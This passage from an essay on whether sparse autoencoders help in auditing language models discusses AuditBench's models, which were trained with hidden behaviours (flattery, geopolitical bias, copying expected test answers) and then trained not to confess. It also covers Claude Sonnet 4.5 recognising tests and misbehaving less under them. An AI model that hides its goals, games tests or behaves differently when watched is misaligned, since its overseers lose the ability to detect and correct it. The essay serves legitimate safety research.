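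Smith and colleagues count the game among the signs that SAEs could be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour. But Marks later said that semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was a good baseline. He concluded that people can understand training data without interpretability tools more easily than he had realised. An auditor who has the model but not its training data can't use such a search, so SAEs could still be useful there. The game had four teams and one model, so it can't show how much any single tool contributed, and the teams can't replay it now that they know the answer.

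AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh each time. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering users, preferring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and writing code that passes impossible tests by copying in the expected answers. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a simpler or a more effective method.

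The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always chat with the target model, and in each experiment it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must make ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with every tool.

The SAE tool gives the agent a list of latents that fired while the target model read 50 fixed prompts. The list initially contains the 50 strongest latents on each token. A language model then removes latents that concern only grammar or formatting, and tokens whose latents have no common theme.

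With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, none of which uses the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They use a helper model to write many varied prompts at once. With one tool, the target continues raw text outside the usual chat format. With another, it writes the user's next message instead of its own, and with the third, it continues an answer that the helper has begun. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

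As a group, tools that use the model's activations helped mainly on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and received the simpler training against confessing. On those models, the tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that received the more effective training against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

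SAEs did help in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE's latents for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 runs each, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14.

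In another case, the agent failed to use a relevant clue from the SAE. For the model that copied in test answers, the active latents included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested whether the model was cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Peng and colleagues rely on the ease of checking when they argue that discovery tolerates unreliable latents. AuditBench suggests that coming up with the right hypothesis can be the harder problem, at least for a small model working alone.

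### What a fair test of discovery needs

AuditBench is the most systematic comparison of these tools, but it doesn't give them equal resources. Its 25,000-token limit excludes the tools' output. A single call to one of the best prompting tools can try 100 scenarios, and neither the helper model's writing nor the target's replies count towards the limit. The SAE tool takes no input and always returns the same list, so an agent investigating a suspicious answer can't check which latents fire on it, which a person using an SAE would probably do first. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the raw output was too long and noisy for the agent and better support could improve the results.

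The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, before anyone had planted the behaviours. It can show which existing latents become more active, but it could not have learned a latent for anything new. Training an SAE on each target model might help, though any comparison would then have to count the extra training against the SAE.

Tuning the tools on the test models can also bias the results. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the 56 models to develop their tools, and their overall results appear to include those models. SAEs got their best result on the model that opposed AI regulation, which was one of the 12 that the researchers had used to choose the tool's settings. The tools that beat SAEs on that model had also been tuned on it.

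Blinding and time limits would have made the dataset cases more informative. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that a probe can reveal the punctuation flaw, but not how long someone would take to find it that way. To measure this, a researcher could give the uncorrected dataset to two groups who know nothing about the flaw, one with an SAE and one with ordinary probes, and give both the same number of hours. If the main advantage of SAEs is convenience, the SAE group would find more flaws in that time. An experiment with unlimited time would not reveal this advantage.

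Planted behaviours should also resemble natural ones. AuditBench's models learned their behaviours through narrow extra training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, easily read part of a model's activations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder for every tool to find. Natural flaws, such as the question marks in DeepMind's data, avoid this problem, but nobody knows how many others the same search missed. Researchers could collect flaws that developers have already found by other means in real datasets and models, then give the uncorrected versions to investigators who don't know about the flaws. This would bring them closer to a test whose flaws are both natural and known in advance.

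## What success or failure on a task shows about the tool

Even a well-designed test shows only whether SAEs helped with one task. Drawing a conclusion about SAEs in general takes a further argument, which Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both made in early 2025. It has three premises:

1. If SAEs reveal how a model works, they should let people do something they couldn't easily do before.
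2. The chosen task is one where that kind of insight would help.
3. The baseline is strong and the comparison is fair.

If all three are true and SAEs keep failing, the failures are evidence against SAEs. The researcher Stephen Casper had made a similar argument about interpretability as a whole on the podcast AXRP (2023), saying that engineering applications would show whether the field was making progress.

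How much a failure shows depends heavily on the second premise, as some invented numbers make clear. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that SAEs are useful or useless, and that useless SAEs would fail a given test 95% of the time. If useful SAEs would fail only 20% of the time, one failure lowers the probability that SAEs are useful from 50% to

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

Suppose most tasks don't suit SAEs, so that useful SAEs would fail 70% of the time and useless ones 95%. If we start with a 50% probability that SAEs are useful, one failure lowers it only to 42%. Four independent failures would lower it to 23%, so repetition can make up for a doubtful choice of task. But the published failures aren't fully independent, because the probing and steering studies relied mainly on *Gemma Scope* SAEs, and a flaw in those could explain several bad results. Kantamneni and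 colleagues' replication on Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from another group, partly addresses this concern.

### DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind would give fundamental SAE research lower priority, at least for a while. They called their own probing results disheartening but not enough on their own to change course. Other groups had reported failures in probing, unlearning and steering at about the same time, and most of the successes against proper baselines came from niche or contrived settings. They reasoned that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were a big step forward. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, also cited faults in the SAEs themselves, including absorption, missing features and latents that fail to activate on cases they should detect.

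The decision also depended on how much effort SAEs deserved. The team thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when they seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, SAEs could still be useful, but they no longer justified so much work. The team planned to study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

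Smith and colleagues still expected to use SAEs to investigate puzzling behaviour. They acknowledged that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones, but took Matryoshka SAEs as a sign that some faults could be fixed. They therefore advised researchers to spend less time improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more time finding and fixing the faults that make SAEs perform poorly on practical tasks. They also suggested looking for SAEs that take much less compute to train, even if their quality is somewhat lower.

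### Whether a perfect SAE would win

A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's *Takeaways* post challenged the second premise by imagining a perfect SAE. It captures every feature the model represents at one layer, each in its most basic form. Each latent points exactly along its feature, and the reconstruction has no error. With such an SAE for every part of the model, researchers could basically work out how the model computes its answers.

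Even a perfect SAE could underperform at sparse probing. The model may represent the concept being probed at a different layer, or may not represent it as a separate feature at all. For example, Gemma 2 9B might have no feature for whether one sentence follows from another unless the prompt asks about it. The concept may also combine more features than a sparse probe can use.

Suppose that 101 independent features each count equally for or against the label "harmful", that each is as likely to point one way as the other, and that the majority decides. An ordinary probe that weighs them all equally is always right. A probe on $k$ latents of the perfect SAE is right with a probability of about

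$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{k}{101}}$$

which is 63% when $k = 16$. With all 101 latents it would never be wrong, so the loss comes entirely from the limit on the probe.

This can't explain all of DeepMind's results. Linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions had no such limit, but they also fell short on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAEs had lost information that a perfect SAE would have kept.

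Someone replying to the commenter accepted that the probing results matter little to people who want SAEs only for finding features without labels. But even if SAEs accurately capture the model's own concepts, they are much less useful in practice when people need different concepts.

Marks raised a related objection with Nanda, who had said that a complete decomposition into clear concepts should have done better on unfamiliar prompts. Marks replied that sparse probing tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classifiers and not about SAEs.

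Smith and colleagues partly concede the point. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that each concept would have its own latent or small group of latents. After the experiment, they were much less sure that even an optimal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of prompt.

Nanda replied that if people justify SAEs by their usefulness, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He also treated the size of the gap as evidence. He would have been happy with a slightly worse result, but a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, whatever the reason.

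However, with SAEs that had extra training on chat data, probes on five or more latents performed nearly as well as the linear probe, though a small gap usually remained. The failure of single latents is good evidence that no individual latent in the original SAEs represented harmful intent, but the evidence that the latents together lacked the concept is weaker.

The failure counts for more because Smith and colleagues had predicted that SAEs would succeed. Anyone can call a task unsuitable after SAEs have failed on it, and if defenders of SAEs always did so, no result could count against them.

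In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks tries to identify in advance the tasks suited to interpretability, which he defines as techniques that rely on human understanding of a model's internal computation. He expects ordinary machine learning to work better on problems that are easy to see in a model's inputs and outputs, because developers can collect examples and train on them. He therefore doubts that interpretability will produce the best classifiers, the best control over a model's style or the best defences against jailbreaks. These include most of the tasks on which SAEs have done badly.

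He expects interpretability to help when something prevents developers from collecting or judging the data they need. In one of his examples, every X-ray showing pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy one from another. A classifier trained on them learns to recognise the hospital, and correcting the data might mean moving sick patients. Researchers can imitate this problem by withholding data they have, as Marks and colleagues did with male nurses and female professors. They can then use the withheld data to check whether the method worked.

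### What a strong baseline counts against

A simpler method may beat SAEs because SAEs are a poor way to interpret a model or because the task didn't need interpretation. Marks tells these explanations apart by looking at which method won. Semantic search, which did well in the auditing game, doesn't use the model's internals, so he treats its success almost entirely as evidence that the task didn't need interpretability.

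He draws a different conclusion from the finding that linear probes revealed the same dataset flaws as SAEs. To find those flaws, researchers had to study what the probes responded to, which is arguably interpretability too. The result mostly shifts credit from SAEs to another way of interpreting models.

A probe that only sorts prompts into harmful and harmless is not interpretability by Marks's definition, because nobody tries to understand the direction it has learned. When such a probe beats SAEs, he concludes that interpretability as a whole is less necessary for the task than people thought. By this reasoning, DeepMind's result should have lowered the team's expectations of other interpretability methods too. The probe is the better choice for a company that just wants a detector, but whether the result counts against SAEs alone or interpretability as a whole matters to researchers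 deciding whether to improve SAEs, try another interpretability method, or work on something else.

Researchers also have to decide what competing methods may use. In *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, Marks distinguishes a fair fight, in which every method works under the same restrictions, from a no-holds-barred contest, which has none. His removal of gender from a profession classifier was a fair fight, because no method could use data that separated gender from profession. Without that restriction, someone could generate biographies of female professors and male nurses, and Marks is sure his method would lose. He thinks a fair fight is usually enough to validate an insight, even on a toy problem. A developer choosing a tool would also need to know whether such restrictions ever apply in practice.

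### What one success shows

Marks wants interpretability researchers to show practical successes because he worries that some of their findings may be illusory and others may be true but unimportant. His example of the first problem is saliency maps, which are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier. They looked equally convincing when researchers applied them to a network with random weights, so they may have been doing little more than detecting edges. A finding is less likely to be illusory or unimportant if it lets people solve a problem that nobody else can solve.

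A single success is weaker evidence if researchers tried several tasks and reported the best. In the invented example where useful SAEs succeed on 30% of tasks, useless ones succeed on 5% by luck. Success on one task chosen in advance would raise the probability that SAEs are useful from 50% to 86%. If researchers tried ten independent tasks, useful SAEs would succeed on at least one 97% of the time, and useless ones 40% of the time. A reported success would then raise the probability only to 71%.

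SAEs can also succeed for a different reason than researchers think. After the result on deleting gendered words, Marks wrote that he would worry SHIFT was only "fancy token deletion" until it succeeded on a task where deletion fails.

A similar doubt arises with an application that Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) presents as an example for the field. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. The higher rate seems to show how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the tests, though the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting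 it could itself have caused the bad behaviour. DeepMind's researchers mention this possibility but don't think it happened.

The example is also evidence against SAEs, at least for steering. The best method used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. DeepMind's researchers say that while working on SAEs, they would have predicted SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

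Even several genuine successes might not be enough to justify SAEs. Smith and colleagues point out that SAEs must also be worth the resources spent developing and training them, which depends on how often they help, by how much, and on which tasks.

### When the score becomes the target

*A Pragmatic Vision* describes how the DeepMind team now works. The researchers choose a real goal, which they call their North Star, such as detecting deception in future models. They usually can't test this goal directly, so they look for a proxy task they can test on current models. They then try simple methods, such as prompting and probing, before anything more complicated.

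One research team now thinks it made significant mistakes in 2024 by measuring progress on SAEs with the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. New designs reduced reconstruction error, but the team could not say how low it needed to be, or how a lower error affected what SAEs could do. The team learned far more from tests such as probing and unlearning.

A task score can become misleading once people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. DeepMind's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits that it should lie. This detector could score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

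A developer could easily rig an SAE to do well on sparse probing without helping anyone understand the model better. They could train a linear probe for each of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, then add 113 latents to a ReLU SAE. Each new latent would compute the output of one probe, scaled up so that the test selects it, and would have a decoder vector of zero. Sparse probing with one latent would then be about as accurate as ordinary probing, and the reconstruction would not change.

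Nobody has proposed anything this crude, but subtler versions of the problem could arise in ordinary work. Kantamneni and Engels want researchers to train SAEs with losses that reward good downstream performance, and say that Goodfire has partly done so by prioritising steering in its recent releases. An SAE trained this way could improve only on the rewarded tasks. To detect that, evaluators would need tasks that the developers had not used.

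Keeping the optimisation target separate from the final measurement also helps. In the Sonnet case, searching for a direction that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested was reasonable. Searching for one that raised the rate of misbehaviour would have been a mistake, because the rate would then have shown only that the search worked.

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh considers the whole approach an unstable compromise and tells researchers to "either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric". DeepMind's researchers had already suggested tasks that require both, such as finding a model's hidden goal, or using an explanation of its behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving. Scores on these tasks are harder to raise without understanding the model, but not impossible. Semantic search succeeded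 in the auditing game without that understanding, though it might not work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself.

### Complete and partial understanding

The right measure also depends on how much understanding people want. During the exchange with Nanda and others, Marks realised that many people had seen SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that requires an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. Anything an SAE leaves out is a problem for this plan because it could include something dangerous. The plan therefore needs low reconstruction error and low substitution loss, but absorption shows that these are not sufficient.

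Marks had never relied on that plan. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague, approximate version should already be useful, and he is content to treat SAEs as sophisticated clustering with a loose connection to the model's mechanisms. He puts about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expects most of the rest to come from overseeing how a model reasons when no available data can isolate that reasoning. An SAE with substantial reconstruction error could serve either purpose. Researchers can test the first use with blind searches for flaws and the second with contests in which they withhold the decisive data.

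DeepMind's team has also given up on complete understanding as its main goal. It still considers SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, but it advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset instead. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In a 2026 position paper, Barez, Haklay and colleagues propose judging interpretability research in general by whether it leads to decisions and interventions outside the field. Their companion guide rates most existing work low on both how specific the proposed action is and whether anyone has tested it.

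Leo Gao, first author of the 2024 paper on GPT-4's SAE, defends the aim of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). He compares it to using a debugger on a faulty program instead of adding print statements. Each print statement gives a little information, and together they may mislead, while a debugger can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

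Gao doesn't want to return to reconstruction error as the measure of success. One test he favours has researchers explain when each feature is active, predict the activations from those explanations alone, and run the model on the predictions. If the model's performance drops, the explanations have missed something. This is much stricter than ordinary substitution, which an SAE can pass even if nobody understands its latents. According to Gao, every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones.

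The progress he describes comes mainly from training new models to be easier to interpret. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels can explain a behaviour roughly as complex as GPT-2's choice between two names. The 2022 analysis of that choice needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. This is encouraging for the complete aim, but it isn't evidence that SAEs can achieve it on existing models.

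In the comments, one critic replied that complete understanding is impossible because models absorb so much detail about the world. Even a full answer about one behaviour would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. The critic asked how settling for merely more reliable answers would differ from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter answered that deeper understanding could ultimately achieve more. When developers optimise a model against a probe or similar signal, they encourage it to hide whatever the signal detects, but an account of the underlying mechanism may be harder to evade.

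DeepMind's researchers accept the pursuit of complete understanding as one bet among several, but they also want to judge it by results on tasks. The two sides disagree about the first premise, that real insight should already make something new possible. Kantamneni and Engels acknowledge that many great scientific advances took years to prove useful. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. DeepMind's team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

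Marks uses neuroscience to illustrate the difficulty. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their field would produce a truth serum. The field has presumably made real progress, but as far as he knows, no drug based on neuroscience works better than alcohol. An outsider can't tell whether the field needs a few more insights or is nowhere near succeeding. Success on even a toy problem would be some evidence that it is close. SAEs that haven't made anything new possible could likewise be the right approach but far from fully developed. Their supporters would then need another way to show progress, and Gao's strictest tests don't show any yet.
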